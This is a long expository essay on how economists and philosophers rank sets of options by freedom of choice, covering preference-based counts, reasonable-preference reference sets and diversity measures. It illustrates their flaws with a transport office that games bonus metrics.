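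The requirement is weak, and the best-option rule nearly satisfies it. If Ana strictly prefers the train to the bus, the train is an option in {train, bus} whose loss would matter. The axiom therefore doesn't imply that Jill loses freedom when an official assigns her the career she likes best. It conflicts with the best-option rule only when two options tie for best. If Ana likes the train and the tram equally, losing either one leaves her with an equally good option, so under the best-option rule she loses no freedom.

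Potoms and Lauwers amend the rule to deal with such ties. To compare A and B, they pool the options, find the best ones in the pool, and count how many of these each set contains. The set with more of them ranks higher. {train, tram} now beats {train}, while {train, bus} still ties with {train}.

That is a sensible result for trains and trams, but not for the red car and the blue car. Someone who doesn't care about colour likes the two cars equally, so under the amended rule having both gives her more freedom than having one. Puppe's axiom alone implies this if the cars are separate options, because {red car, blue car} must then contain an option whose removal reduces her freedom. The transport office could therefore earn its bonus again by listing the best train twice, which would cost less than adding any other equally good option.

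Averaging rules, by contrast, rank a pair of options strictly between its two members. If Ana prefers the train to the bus, then {train} ≻ {train, bus} ≻ {bus}. Arlegi and Dimitrov let poorly known options count against a set, but under an averaging rule even a familiar option can lower a set's ranking because it is worse than the best one. Potoms and Lauwers connect such rules with temptation, the effort of thinking and limited attention, all of which can make a longer menu worse for the person choosing from it.

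If two sets have equally good best options, the averaging rules favour the set with fewer inferior options. If one set has a better best option, it ranks higher only if it doesn't have too many more inferior options than the other set. The larger the gap between the two best options, the more extra inferior options it can have. In the simplest version, the number of extra inferior options can't exceed the number of steps between the two best options in the chooser's ranking.

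In the example of Ana's four ways to get to work, the train is two steps above the bus, so a set whose best option is the train can contain up to two inferior options and still rank above {bus}, as {train, tram, three-hour bus} does. Adding the bus to that set gives it three inferior options, so {train, tram, bus, three-hour bus} no longer ranks above {bus}, even though it offers Ana the same bus as well as the train and the tram.

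Puppe's axiom and the averaging rules differ most clearly when two options are equally good. His axiom requires the pair to be better than at least one of the options alone, while the averaging rules rank the pair equal to each. When one option is worse than the other, his axiom allows the worse one to add nothing to the value of the set, but under an averaging rule, adding it makes the set worse.

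Averaging would discourage the three-hour bus, but it would also encourage the office to close the tram, since removing any option short of the best raises the ranking. By this measure, an official who stripped Jill of every career except civil engineering would have made her freer. Averaging may be a reasonable way to think about a dieter and a dessert trolley, but as a measure of freedom it makes the original paradox worse.

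### Raising the score by changing the person

All the rules that use the chooser's preferences have a further problem, which is that those preferences can adapt to the loss of an option. Suppose Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, and both careers are open to him. Then a new government bans medical education, and Bob gets used to the idea and comes to prefer farming. Costella (2023) discusses this case in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*. She calls preferences adaptive when someone downgrades what used to be the best option because it has become unavailable.

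Under Foster's quality score, Bob's original set scores 2 because its best option, medicine, beats or ties both careers on the list. After the ban he has only farming, which ties with itself and loses to medicine, so the score falls to 1. Once he prefers farming, his measured freedom returns to 2, although the medical schools are still shut.

Costella gets the same result from a ranking that Puppe and Yongsheng Xu published in 2010. The ranking pools two option sets and counts how many of the pool's "essential" options belong to each set. If the essential options are the chooser's favourites, this is the same comparison as in Potoms and Lauwers's amended rule. Before Bob adapts, only the larger set contains his favourite, but afterwards both do, so the sets tie.

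Sen had warned economists about this in a related setting. A disabled man who has resigned himself to his condition and takes pleasure in "small mercies" may score well on any measure of happiness or satisfied desire, even though he can't move about freely. The best-option rule has the same problem because it values options by the preferences of the person whose options are missing.

Bob adapted without anybody trying to make him. Foster distinguishes interference with Jill's options from interference with what she prefers, as when people in her village press her to adopt a local chieftain's preferences. If this pressure makes her want the only job on offer, the best-option rule counts the change as an increase in her freedom. Likewise, a transport office that had cancelled the train could recover its score by using posters to persuade residents that the bus had always been better, which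 would cost much less than running a railway.

Some such campaigns could be honest. If the office truthfully told Ana that the bus had a reliable timetable and this changed her mind, she would have learned something about an option she already had, and her position would arguably have improved. But the rule takes only her final ranking as an input, so it gives the same result whether she was informed, worn down or deceived.

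Counting is immune to all this because it ignores preferences. The mixed rules are partly protected. Even after Bob has adapted, they rank {doctor, farmer} above {farmer} because it has more options, whether they compare number first or use it only to break ties. But suppose the government also opens a career as a clerk, which Bob does not want. Given his changed preferences, {doctor, farmer} and {farmer, clerk} have the same best option and the same size, so both rules rank them equal even though Bob can no longer become a doctor.

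Costella thinks a measure can still use Bob's actual preferences, but in a different way. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she argues that options are valuable partly because people express who they are by turning some of them down. An unchosen option adds to a set in this way if the person can compare it with the best option in the set, isn't indifferent between the two, and has at least one value or concern that doesn't rank it below the best option.

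Suppose Bob now prefers farming overall but still admires the work doctors do. Being able to turn medicine down would let him express how he weighs that admiration against his other concerns. So he still loses something because of the ban, even though he no longer wants the job.

This approach also handles padding well. Duplicates add nothing because the chooser is indifferent between them, and the three-hour bus adds nothing if it is worse than the train in every way Ana cares about. Costella considers a possible counterexample, Chris, who prefers tofu noodles to steak both as a lover of food and because he cares about animals and sustainability. Having steak on the menu still seems to let him make a statement by refusing it. She answers that refusing steak makes a statement only because other people around him like meat, and that in a society without meat lovers the steak would add nothing.

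Her solution seems weakest when preferences have adapted most. If Bob comes to think farming is better than medicine in every respect he cares about, medicine fails the third test, and its loss no longer counts under the measure. A government that wanted to hide the ban would then have to change all of Bob's relevant concerns instead of just his overall preference. That is harder, but a lifetime of deprivation or a thorough education might do it. Most writers on the problem instead judge Bob's options by the preferences that a reasonable person in his position might hold.

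## Counting the options that some reasonable person might choose

If we measure Bob's freedom by his own preferences, he gets it back just by losing interest in medicine. We can avoid this result without returning to plain counting by asking what other people in Bob's position might sensibly want. If a reasonable person with his talents and circumstances might choose to be a doctor, the ban on medical education reduces his freedom, even if he is now content with farming. Similarly, adding the three-hour bus makes nobody freer if no reasonable person would take it while the ordinary bus is running.

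Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, built a formal theory on this idea. They start from a reference set, ℛ, of every preference ordering that a reasonable person might have in the objective position of the person whose freedom is being assessed. ℛ may contain one ordering or many, and the person's own ordering need not be among them. Bob's change in preferences therefore does not affect the measure.

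### Three axioms that conflict

Jones and Sugden call an option significant in a set if at least one ordering in ℛ ranks it strictly above everything else in the set. They then consider three axioms:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* All one-option sets offer the same freedom, as in the theorem about counting.
- *Addition of significant options.* If x is significant in A ∪ {x}, then A ∪ {x} ≻ A.
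- *Addition of insignificant options.* If x is not significant in A ∪ {x}, then A ∪ {x} ∼ A.

The two axioms about adding options nearly restate the middle position. But Jones and Sugden proved that no transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms if there is even one pair of options that every reasonable person would rank the same way.

The ordinary bus and the three-hour bus are such a pair. To someone who has only the three-hour bus, the ordinary bus is a significant option, so {bus, three-hour bus} ≻ {three-hour bus}. To someone who has only the ordinary bus, the three-hour bus is an insignificant option, so {bus, three-hour bus} ∼ {bus}. By transitivity, {bus} ≻ {three-hour bus}. But both sets contain a single option, so they must tie under the first axiom.

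The axioms conflict because they draw on different reasons for valuing options. If choosing matters because it exercises one's judgement, as Mill thought, two people with one option each are equally badly off. But on that view, adding a significant option need not add freedom. Sugden later gave the example of a person who has to think hard about three options because none is obviously better than the others. If she gains a fourth that is plainly the best, she no longer has to think. The axiom that adding a significant option increases freedom makes more sense if what matters is having good things to choose from, but then the person with the ordinary bus is better off than the person with the three-hour bus.

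### Counting the options that come first for somebody

Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, used the reference set ℛ to decide which options to count. Let M(A) be the set of options that are best in A, or tied for best, under at least one ordering in ℛ. Their simple count ranks A ≽ B exactly when |M(A)| ≥ |M(B)|.

Suppose Ana has five ways to get to work. The train takes 40 minutes and costs £4, the tram takes 50 minutes and costs £3, and the ordinary bus, which stops outside her door, takes an hour and costs £2. Cycling takes 55 minutes and is free. The fifth option is a three-hour bus that follows the same route as the ordinary bus and costs £4. A reasonable person in Ana's position might be in a hurry, short of money or unable to walk far, and ℛ contains one ordering for each of these three cases.

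| Commuter | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | train | tram | bicycle | bus | three-hour bus |
| Thrifty | bicycle | bus | tram | train | three-hour bus |
| Unable to walk far | bus | three-hour bus | tram | train | bicycle |

The train, the bicycle and the bus are each somebody's first choice, so the set scores three. The three-hour bus adds nothing to the score, even though one commuter ranks it second, and the transport office would earn no bonus for running it.

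The tram does not count either. It is quicker than the bus and cheaper than the train, and all three commuters rank it third or higher, but none of them would choose it while all five options are available. It would count only if ℛ included someone who wanted that compromise between time and money.

The simple count can also miss losses. If the ordinary bus stops running, the three-hour bus becomes the best option for the commuter who can't walk far. The remaining four options still score three, although that commuter now spends two more hours on each journey. Adding a good option can even lower the score. Suppose the city offers Ana a free ten-minute taxi ride from her door, which all three commuters rank first. Her score falls from three to one, because none of them would choose anything else.

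Pattanaik and Xu also studied a rule that handles both cases. To compare A with B, the rule removes from M(A) any option that every ordering ranks below something in B, and removes from M(B) any option that every ordering ranks below something in A. It then compares how many options remain in each. Under this rule, the set with the taxi scores one and the set without it scores zero, because every ordering ranks the train, the bicycle and the bus below the taxi. Losing the ordinary bus also counts as a loss, since the set with it scores three and the set without it scores two.

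Each count violates one of Jones and Sugden's axioms. The simple count gives every one-option set a score of one, so it satisfies indifference between no-choice situations, but adding a significant option can lower the score, as in the taxi example. Under the cross-checked count, adding a significant option always increases freedom, but {bus} ranks above {three-hour bus}, so one-option sets do not all tie.

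Neither rule handles duplicates well. If the office lists the 7:40 train twice, both entries tie for best in the hurried commuter's ordering, and Ana's score rises to four. Under Jones and Sugden's definition of significance, the second entry is not significant when it is added, because it is not strictly better than the first. But counting the significant options would then leave out the train altogether, since neither of the identical entries is strictly best.

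### Effective freedom

Foster uses the same kind of reference set but applies the best-option rule under each ordering instead of counting options. On his definition, A offers at least as much effective freedom as B if A's best option is at least as good as B's under every ordering in ℛ, and strictly more if it is also strictly better under at least one.

Under this measure, worthless options add nothing. The set {train, bicycle, bus} ties with Ana's full set of five because it already contains each commuter's favourite. Listing the train twice adds nothing either, since the second entry is no better than the first. But removing everything except the train reduces Ana's freedom, because the other two commuters would lose their favourites.

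The ranking can be useful even when the orderings in ℛ disagree about single options. Foster imagines Kamala, a film fan who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. Her two orderings of four films are exact opposites, so she has no consistent preference between any two of them. In either mood, though, the pair with the best dance film and the best fight film beats the pair with the other two.

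The disadvantage is that many pairs of sets remain unranked. For example, {train} and {bus} are unranked because the hurried commuter is better off with the train and the other two with the bus. Ana's five options form 31 option sets, or 465 pairs, and the three orderings leave 192 of those pairs unranked, about two in five. A city could use the ranking to show that cancelling the bus made Ana less free, but not to decide between keeping the bus and keeping the train.

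Foster fills the gaps by counting. He defines a set's effective opportunity set as the set itself plus every option that, under every ordering, is no better than some member of the set. The effective opportunity set of {bicycle, bus} thus includes the three-hour bus, because every commuter prefers the bicycle or the bus to it. Counting the options in these enlarged sets gives a complete ranking that agrees with effective freedom whenever effective freedom can rank two sets.

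### Essential alternatives

In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option essential in a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. Their ranking, which Costella applied to Bob's careers, puts set A above set B if A contains more of the options that are essential in the union of A and B.

Their basic condition is that an option essential in a large set must also be essential in any smaller set that contains it. If losing the bus would matter when Ana also has a train and a bicycle, it must also matter when she has only the bus and the train. Adding better options can make an option inessential, as Ana's free taxi does to the train, but extra options can't make an inessential one essential.

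This approach starts from judgements about which losses matter, so it doesn't strictly need a list of reasonable preferences. But Puppe and Xu cite a theorem that connects the two. If the judgements also satisfy a second consistency condition, roughly that removing some inessential options never makes other inessential ones essential, then there is a list of orderings under which the essential options are exactly those that come first in at least one ordering. Anyone who judges losses consistently in this sense is therefore acting as if she had such a list.

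If ℛ defines the essential options, all these rules apply to Ana's three commuters. The rules produce very different results for {train, tram, three-hour bus} and {bicycle, bus}.

| Rule | {train, tram, three-hour bus} | {bicycle, bus} | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 3 | 2 | {train, tram, three-hour bus} |
| Pattanaik and Xu's simple count | 3 | 2 | {train, tram, three-hour bus} |
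| Pattanaik and Xu's cross-checked count | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Foster's count of effective opportunity sets | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Puppe and Xu's count of essential options | 1 | 2 | {bicycle, bus} |
| Effective freedom | – | – | unranked |

The simple count treats each set separately. Without the bicycle and the bus, the thrifty commuter would take the tram and the one who can't walk far would take the three-hour bus, so both options count. Puppe and Xu judge the options in the combined set, where neither the tram nor the three-hour bus is anybody's first choice. Their rule seems fairer to {bicycle, bus} because that set gives two of the three commuters their favourite.

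But Puppe and Xu's rule can produce a cycle. Suppose Ana could take a fast train, any of three slow trains, a bicycle or a car. Reasonable people all prefer the fast train to any slow one, but they disagree about which slow train is best and whether to take a train at all. The rule ranks the three slow trains above {bicycle, car} by three essential options to two, {bicycle, car} above {fast train} by two to one, and {fast train} above the three slow trains by one to zero. The cross-checked count gives the same cycle with the same scores.

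Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only when the options can be sorted into tiers such that the essential options in any set are all those in its highest tier. This would happen if people could tell only whether an option was acceptable. The rule would then count acceptable options, and would count unacceptable ones only when neither set contained an acceptable one. Ana's options don't fit this pattern, because the train and the tram are both essential when she has only those two, but only the train is essential when she has all five.

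*Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan 2012) explains why such trouble is common. A freedom ranking also ranks one-option sets, so a rule that starts from several orderings has to combine them into a single ranking of options, much as a voting system combines ballots. Voting theorists have long known that this often can't be done without violating some attractive condition.

### Future tastes and other people's tastes

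So far ℛ has represented different people who might be in Ana's position. It could also represent Ana herself on different days, as in Kreps's argument that spare options work like insurance.

The economist Kenneth Arrow turned the idea into a measure of freedom in 1995. For each preference a person might turn out to have, he multiplies the utility of the best option in the set by the probability of that preference, then adds up the results. Foster applies this to Kamala, who is equally likely to be in the mood for a dance film or a fight film. A dance film is worth 5 to her on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, while a fight film is worth −3 and 3. Either film alone has an expected value of zero. With both available, she gets 5 or 3 depending on her mood, so the pair is worth 4.

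Arrow's measure ranks every pair of sets, but it requires agreement on utilities and probabilities. The measure ranks one set at least as high as another under every assignment of probabilities if and only if the first set offers at least as much effective freedom.

An option's value also depends on when people learn what they want. Suppose a third film is worth zero to Kamala in either mood. If she can choose after learning her mood, it adds nothing to the other two. But if she has to buy her ticket in advance, she might well prefer it, since it is the only film she can't end up disliking. Similarly, Ana's tram never comes first, but it is the only option that no ordering ranks below third. A cautious person who had to buy a season ticket before knowing what her mornings would be like might therefore choose it. A measure that counts only first choices gives the office no reason to build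 the tram.

The two interpretations differ on options that a person is sure she will never want. Suppose Ana is sure she will never want to attend a religious service, and she is right. For Kreps and Arrow, a ban on services does not reduce her freedom, because the chance that she will want to attend one is zero. For Jones and Sugden, the ban does reduce her freedom, as long as a reasonable person in her position might want to worship.

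Counting the options that some reasonable person might choose seems a better account of freedom than Arrow's approach. Like the best-option rule, Arrow's approach lets a well-informed government take away whatever people are certain not to use, without any measured loss of freedom. But Arrow's probabilities are facts about Ana that someone could try to estimate, while people will disagree about what a reasonable person might want, because that is a matter of judgement.

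### Who decides what is reasonable?

Officials who draw up a narrow list can impose their own tastes. If they think that only the hurried commuter's ordering is reasonable, all five options together score one, the same as the train alone, and the office can cancel everything else. If Ana is thrifty, she loses her bicycle route, which she likes best, but her measured freedom stays the same. The best-option rule would at least have used her own preferences.

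A long list of orderings causes the opposite problem. Suppose officials add two orderings to the original three. One belongs to a commuter who ranks the tram first because she wants to spend at most £3, be at work within the hour and not cycle. The other belongs to a keen reader who enjoys three hours on a bus and so ranks it first. Each of the five options then comes first for somebody. An option that is best out of all five is also best in any smaller set that contains it, so every option counts in every set. Pattanaik and Xu's two counts, Puppe and Xu's rule and Foster's count of effective opportunity sets all reduce to counting the options.

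Five options can be put in strict order in 120 ways, but five of those orderings are enough to produce this result, provided each ranks a different option first. Effective freedom also becomes less useful, because one set can rank above another only if it contains all the other's options, and the number of unranked pairs rises from 192 to 285. An office that wanted to be paid for the three-hour bus would need only one passenger who liked it best and whom officials accepted as reasonable. Researchers who measure power by the goals a person could attain have a similar problem, because somebody has to choose the goals.

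Jones and Sugden took ℛ as given and worked out what follows from it, without trying to settle who counts as reasonable. They could prove their theorem without specifying the list, because the conflict between their axioms arises for any list on which everyone agrees about at least one pair of options, but a city that pays bonuses has to write an actual list.

Costella divides attempts to define reasonable preferences into substantive and procedural ones. Substantive definitions specify which preferences are reasonable. The test might be an objective standard, whether a person might come to hold the preference, or whether a large enough share of society already does. She doubts that people could generally agree on any such definition. A survey looks like the least paternalist method. Requiring that at least, say, one commuter in a hundred share a preference would exclude the keen reader's,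 but the same minimum would exclude the preferences of a small religious minority. Surveys can also bring back the problem of adaptive preferences on a larger scale. If every woman in Jill's society has given up on engineering, a measure based on a survey of women will show no loss of freedom when the profession is closed to them.

Arrow's probabilities would avoid the sharp cutoff, since a taste held by one person in ten thousand would get very little weight instead of full weight or none. But the rare religion would also get very little weight.

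Sugden later moved away from lists of reasonable preferences. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden 2005) starts from the economists' convention of treating each person's preferences as that person's standard of value, which becomes awkward if those preferences shift with mood and context. In the approach he later developed, which *Preferences versus opportunities* discusses, opportunities have value whether or not people's choices reveal consistent and stable preferences. He argued in 2018 that people who know how variable their preferences are will see that having more options is always in their interest. He has in mind a responsible person rather than a rational one, someone who identifies with her own past, present and future actions even if they don't fit together.

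Under this view, officials have no say over which preferences count. It works well as a restraint on them because it counts every option they take away as a loss. It is much less useful for deciding what to reward. Ana might one day want to spend three hours on a bus, so the office could run a three-hour bus route and claim to have served her interests.

Costella describes a procedural definition from the philosopher Constanze Binder that looks more promising. Binder starts from the person's own values. One option ranks at least as high as another if it is no worse by any of these values, and the reasonable preferences are all the complete orderings consistent with that partial ranking. If Ana cares about speed and price, cycling beats the ordinary bus on both, and the train is faster than the three-hour bus for the same fare. Nothing beats the train, the tram or the bicycle on both, so each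 comes first in some reasonable ordering. The tram now counts, and the three-hour bus still doesn't. If Ana also cares about not having to walk far, the ordinary bus counts too, but the three-hour bus doesn't, because it involves no less walking than the ordinary bus and is slower and more expensive.

Costella objects that people may not know how each of their values ranks their options, and that outsiders would find it hard to learn this from them. The office could also exploit the definition. Suppose Ana cares only about speed and price and has no bicycle. If the office set the three-hour bus's fare a penny below the ordinary bus's, the three-hour bus would be her cheapest way to work and would count as much as the tram.

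## Measuring how different the options are

One way to avoid deciding which preferences are reasonable is to ignore preferences and measure freedom by the variety of the options. Officials would then have to agree only on how different the options are, which seems easier than agreeing on what people might reasonably want. Van Hees assumes that variety should count, but notes that Carter argues against it.

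### Grouping similar options

The simplest version needs only yes-or-no judgements about whether two options are similar. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, sort the options in a set into as few groups as possible, so that any two options in the same group are similar. Under their rule, a set that needs more groups offers more freedom. Discussing this rule in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) suggest that objective judgement or social norms, rather than the chooser's own opinion, should determine which options are similar.

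This handles the example of the train and the two cars. {blue car, red car} needs one group and {train, red car} needs two, so adding a train to a single car raises the number of groups, but adding a second car doesn't. A hundred cars in different colours would still form one group, and so would a train listed twice.

Two options can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Suppose trains leave at 7:40, 7:50 and 8:00, and people regard two trains as similar if they leave at most ten minutes apart. Sorting the 7:40 and the 8:00 into groups of similar trains requires two groups. Adding the 7:50 doesn't change that number, because the 7:50 can go in either group.

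Pattanaik and Xu derived the rule from three axioms. Under the first, all one-option sets tie. Under the second, if the options in a set are all similar to one another, a new option adds nothing when it is similar to all of them, and adds something when it differs from at least one. For the third, suppose A ranks at least as high as B, and C at least as high as D, where C and D each contain only similar options. Then A and C together must rank at least as high as B and D together, provided that A and C share no options, B and D share no options, and adding C to A increases the number of groups. A matching condition covers strict rankings. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, later derived the same rule from different axioms.

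The rule's weakness is that it treats similarity as all or nothing. Van Hees points out that a blue train and a red bus offer exactly as much freedom under this rule as a blue train and a glass of red wine. If no two options are similar, the rule just counts options. The transport office could therefore make its three-hour bus count as much as a tram by making it just different enough from the ordinary bus that people stop calling the two similar.

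### Measuring distances

Numbers can express degrees of difference. Suppose the people of Ana's city agree on these distances between four ways to get to work:

| | Train | Blue car | Red car | Three-hour bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Blue car | 6 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Red car | 6 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Three-hour bus | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

These distances can be turned into a score for a set in several ways. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Gravel and Bervoets, 2004) gives axioms for a rule based only on the two most dissimilar options. Like the range ranking, this rule leaves out everything between the extremes. Adding up the distances between all pairs avoids that fault but counts the same difference repeatedly. If Ana already has a train and a red car, the blue car adds 7 to the total, because it is 6 away from the train and 1 away from the red car.

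Bossert and colleagues avoid the double counting by removing options one at a time. At each step they remove the option with the closest nearest neighbour, using the next-nearest to break ties, and record the distance between that option and its nearest neighbour. The score is the sum of these distances. With the train and both cars, they remove one car first, which adds 1. The remaining car and the train are 6 apart, so the total is 7. Bossert and colleagues show that this method gives the same ranking as a measure the economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992.

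| Set | Fewest groups | Largest distance | Sum of all distances | Removing options one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {blue car, red car} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {train, red car} | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {train, blue car, red car} | 2 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| {train, three-hour bus} | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last column looks the most sensible for the cars, but with this method, oddly, an option can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one, as Nehring and Puppe point out in *Diversity*. Adding a red car to {train} raises the score by 6. Adding it to {train, three-hour bus} raises the score by 7, from 8 to 15, even though Ana already had more variety.

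### Van Hees's impossibility results

Van Hees's distance-based version of the independence axiom requires a way to say how far an option is from a whole set. Distances between pairs of options don't settle this, so he tried six definitions. He tested them against several conditions:

- *Restricted independence.* If two sets tie, adding the same option to both favours the set from which that option is farther away. If one set already offers more freedom, it stays ahead as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.
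- *Weak restricted composition.* If either of two options could join a set, the more distant one would add more freedom.
- *Restricted composition.* If two sets tie and each gains an option, the set that gains the more distant option moves ahead. A set that was already ahead stays ahead if its new option is at least as distant as the other's.

In each condition about ties, equal distances leave the sets tied.

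The most familiar definition is the distance to the nearest option in the set. One of van Hees's examples, holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks, shows how it fails. Since all one-option sets tie, {1} ∼ {4}. The three-week holiday is two weeks away from the one-week holiday but only one week away from the four-week holiday, so adding it to both sets gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option in each of these sets, so adding it to both preserves the order, and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

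But we could add the holidays in the opposite order. Adding the two-week holiday first gives {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}, and then adding the three-week holiday gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. So each of the two final sets offers more freedom than the other, which is impossible. This contradiction arises even if the ranking isn't transitive.

Using the farthest option instead leads to the same kind of contradiction. So does using a weighted mixture of the nearest and farthest distances, although that proof needs five evenly spaced options and restricted composition. Adding options one way makes {1, 2, 4, 5} tie with {1, 2, 3, 5}, while adding them another way ranks {1, 2, 4, 5} higher.

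All three definitions ignore some of the options in the set, so van Hees next used the distances to every option. He found that if the distance to a set is the sum of the distances to its members, ranking sets by the sum of all their pairwise distances satisfies every condition above. But a near-copy of an existing option can add a great deal to this sum. Suppose someone can take a holiday of 7 or 21 days. A 14-day holiday is 7 days away from each, so it adds 14. A 6-day holiday is 1 day away from one and 15 from the other, so it adds 16. The ranking therefore favours adding the 6-day holiday, even though it is nearly the same as the 7-day one.

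Van Hees rules this out with another axiom, insensitivity to small differences. An option very close to something already in the set can't add more freedom than an option far from everything in it. If one day is a small difference and a week is a large one, the 14-day holiday must add at least as much as the 6-day one. Weak restricted composition requires the opposite, so no ranking can satisfy both. Averaging the distances also violates insensitivity to small differences in this example, since it gives 7 for the 14-day holiday and 8 for the 6-day one.

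His last attempt adds a weighted nearest distance to a weighted sum, so that a new option scores lower if it is close to an existing one. With equal weights this gets the example right, because the 14-day holiday scores 21 and the 6-day holiday 17. But if the set contains holidays of 7, 14, 28 and 35 days, a 21-day holiday scores 7 + 42 = 49, while a 6-day holiday scores 1 + 60 = 61. If the nearest distance is given more weight, the contradiction still appears, but with a longer list of holidays.

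These results show that one number, the distance between an option and a set, can't contain all the information that van Hees's conditions require. They don't rule out measuring variety. The method of removing options one at a time uses the nearest distance and still avoids contradiction, because it relies on a weaker independence axiom. Van Hees took the results as support for measures of that kind and for measures based on attributes.

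### Expected compromise

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposed another solution in *Freedom of Choice and Expected Compromise* (2010). If we pick an option at random from all possible options, including those a person doesn't have, her compromise is the distance between that option and the most similar one she does have. The smaller the expected compromise, the more freedom of choice her set offers.

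Suppose the four ways to get to work in the distance table are the only ones possible and are equally likely to come up. If Ana has the train and the red car, her compromise is 0 for each of those, 1 for the blue car and 8 for the three-hour bus, an average of 2.25. If she has the two cars instead, the average is 3.75. The train and the red car therefore offer more freedom, and adding the blue car to them lowers the average only to 2.

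The measure avoids van Hees's contradictions because it doesn't satisfy all of his conditions. One-option sets no longer always tie. {red car} has an average compromise of 4 and {train} has 5, because the red car is a close substitute for the other car. A more distant option also doesn't always add more freedom. If Ana has only the train, adding the red car reduces her expected compromise more than adding the three-hour bus does, although the bus is farther from the train.

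But this approach requires assuming a complete list of possible options and a probability for each, and the ranking can depend on what is listed. If the list includes both cars, {train, red car} beats {train, three-hour bus}, with averages of 2.25 and 3. If it has just "car" instead, the order reverses, with averages of about 2.7 for the train and the car and 2 for the train and the bus. This is the earlier problem of deciding what counts as one option, but it now extends to options Ana may not have. Gustafsson also developed a version that accounts for the value of the possible options, which would let the three-hour bus count for less. But somebody then has to value the options, and the ranking no longer depends on variety alone.

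### Adding up attributes

In *A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe 2002), a set is worth the total weight of the attributes that its members have between them. Each attribute counts once, however many options have it. For a set S, the formula is

v(S) = the sum of λ_f over every attribute f that at least one option in S has,

where λ_f is the weight of attribute f and is never negative. Nehring and Puppe developed the theory with biodiversity in mind. Whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so having both species is worth less than the sum of their separate values. If being a mammal is the only relevant attribute that any of the species share, a whale and a shark together are worth exactly the sum of theirs.

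For Ana's commute, suppose the weights are 3 for travelling by rail, 2 for being able to read on the way, 1 for travelling by road, 4 for being able to leave at any time, and 0.1 for each car's colour. The train and the red car together score 10.1. The two cars together score only 5.2 because they share everything except colour.

Under the attribute measure, an option never adds more to a set than to a smaller set within it, because the larger set has every attribute the smaller one has and may already have more of the option's attributes. The measure therefore avoids the oddity in the method of removing options one at a time.

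It can also detect differences that distances miss. Nehring and Puppe give an abstract example, restated here with routes to work. Suppose a route may or may not be cheap, step-free, direct and sheltered. Ana has three routes: one with none of these features, one that is direct and sheltered, and one that is cheap and direct. The city could add a route that is step-free and direct, or one that is cheap and sheltered. In either case, any two of her four routes would differ in exactly two features, so a measure that uses only distances between pairs would score the two sets equally. But only the first addition gives her a step-free route. Distances are enough in simpler cases, such as when the attributes form a hierarchy, as in biological classification.

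Measuring difference by weighting attributes can require many weights. Any group of options might share an attribute that no other option has, so four options allow 15 possible attributes and twenty allow more than a million. Nehring and Puppe suggest ways to restrict the list, for example by allowing only intervals such as "takes between 40 and 60 minutes", but somebody must still choose the restriction and set the weights.

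### Very different and no use

A measure of variety may reward the strangest options most, even if they are useless. In Ana's distance table, the three-hour bus is the farthest from the other options. If she has only the train, adding the bus raises her score by 8 under the method of removing options one at a time, while adding a car raises it by 6. If the transport office earns its bonus for variety, it has more reason to add the bus than the car.

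This is likely to happen often, because an option can usually differ more by being worse than by being better. A new service can't be more than 40 minutes faster than a 40-minute train, but it can be slower by any amount. A distance measure counts both kinds of difference equally, so an office looking for the cheapest way to add a different option will tend to find one nobody wants.

Bossert and colleagues say explicitly that a ranking by diversity is not a ranking by desirability. That is a fair defence of their work as description, but it does not justify paying people according to the ranking.

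Attribute weights could solve the problem if they reflected what people value. The three-hour bus goes by road and lets Ana read, but the car already goes by road and the train already lets her read. If the bus's only new attribute is that it passes through eleven villages, and nobody cares about the villages, it adds nothing to {train, red car}. But if the office persuades officials to give village scenery a weight of 1.5, adding the bus earns a bonus. The formula only prevents the office from earning that bonus again by adding another option with the same scenery.

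Nehring and Puppe also discuss a "relative" conception of diversity, which depends on how common each type is. On a widely used index of this kind, the effective number of types, a set with one train and one bus scores 2. If the office adds eight more identical buses, the score falls to about 1.2. Such an index discourages adding duplicates, but a commuter doesn't lose freedom when buses run more often.

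One could instead measure the variety in what people choose. *On Revealed Diversity* (Gaballo and Savaglio, 2013) measures diversity by the different best choices that members of a society make from a set. One of its measures is Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record what a randomly selected person chose. A three-hour bus that nobody takes adds nothing, but neither does a useful service that people happen not to take, so this returns to measuring what people do instead of what they could do. The office can also cheat in a new way, by making a popular service worse. If 90 per cent of commuters take the train and 10 per cent take the bus, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If the office slows the train down until half of them take the bus, the entropy rises to 1 bit.

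### Measuring diversity and value together

Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of welfare, with higher scores always better. An option adds nothing to the set if another scores at least as well on every dimension, which rules out duplicates as well as options that differ only by being worse. In their example, being able to go to work on one leg adds nothing for someone who can already walk there. On speed and cheapness, the original three-hour bus would add nothing to a set that includes the train, which is faster and costs the same £4.

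To score a set A, they take the region A^D of all combinations of scores that some option in A matches or beats on every dimension. They then add up the value of the points in that region:

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over all a in A^D.

Here v(a) is how much the person values a combination of scores, and φ adjusts how much weight high and low values get. If φ is constant, the measure is the size of the region. Squaring the values gives more weight to the best options, and taking their square roots gives relatively more weight to modest ones.

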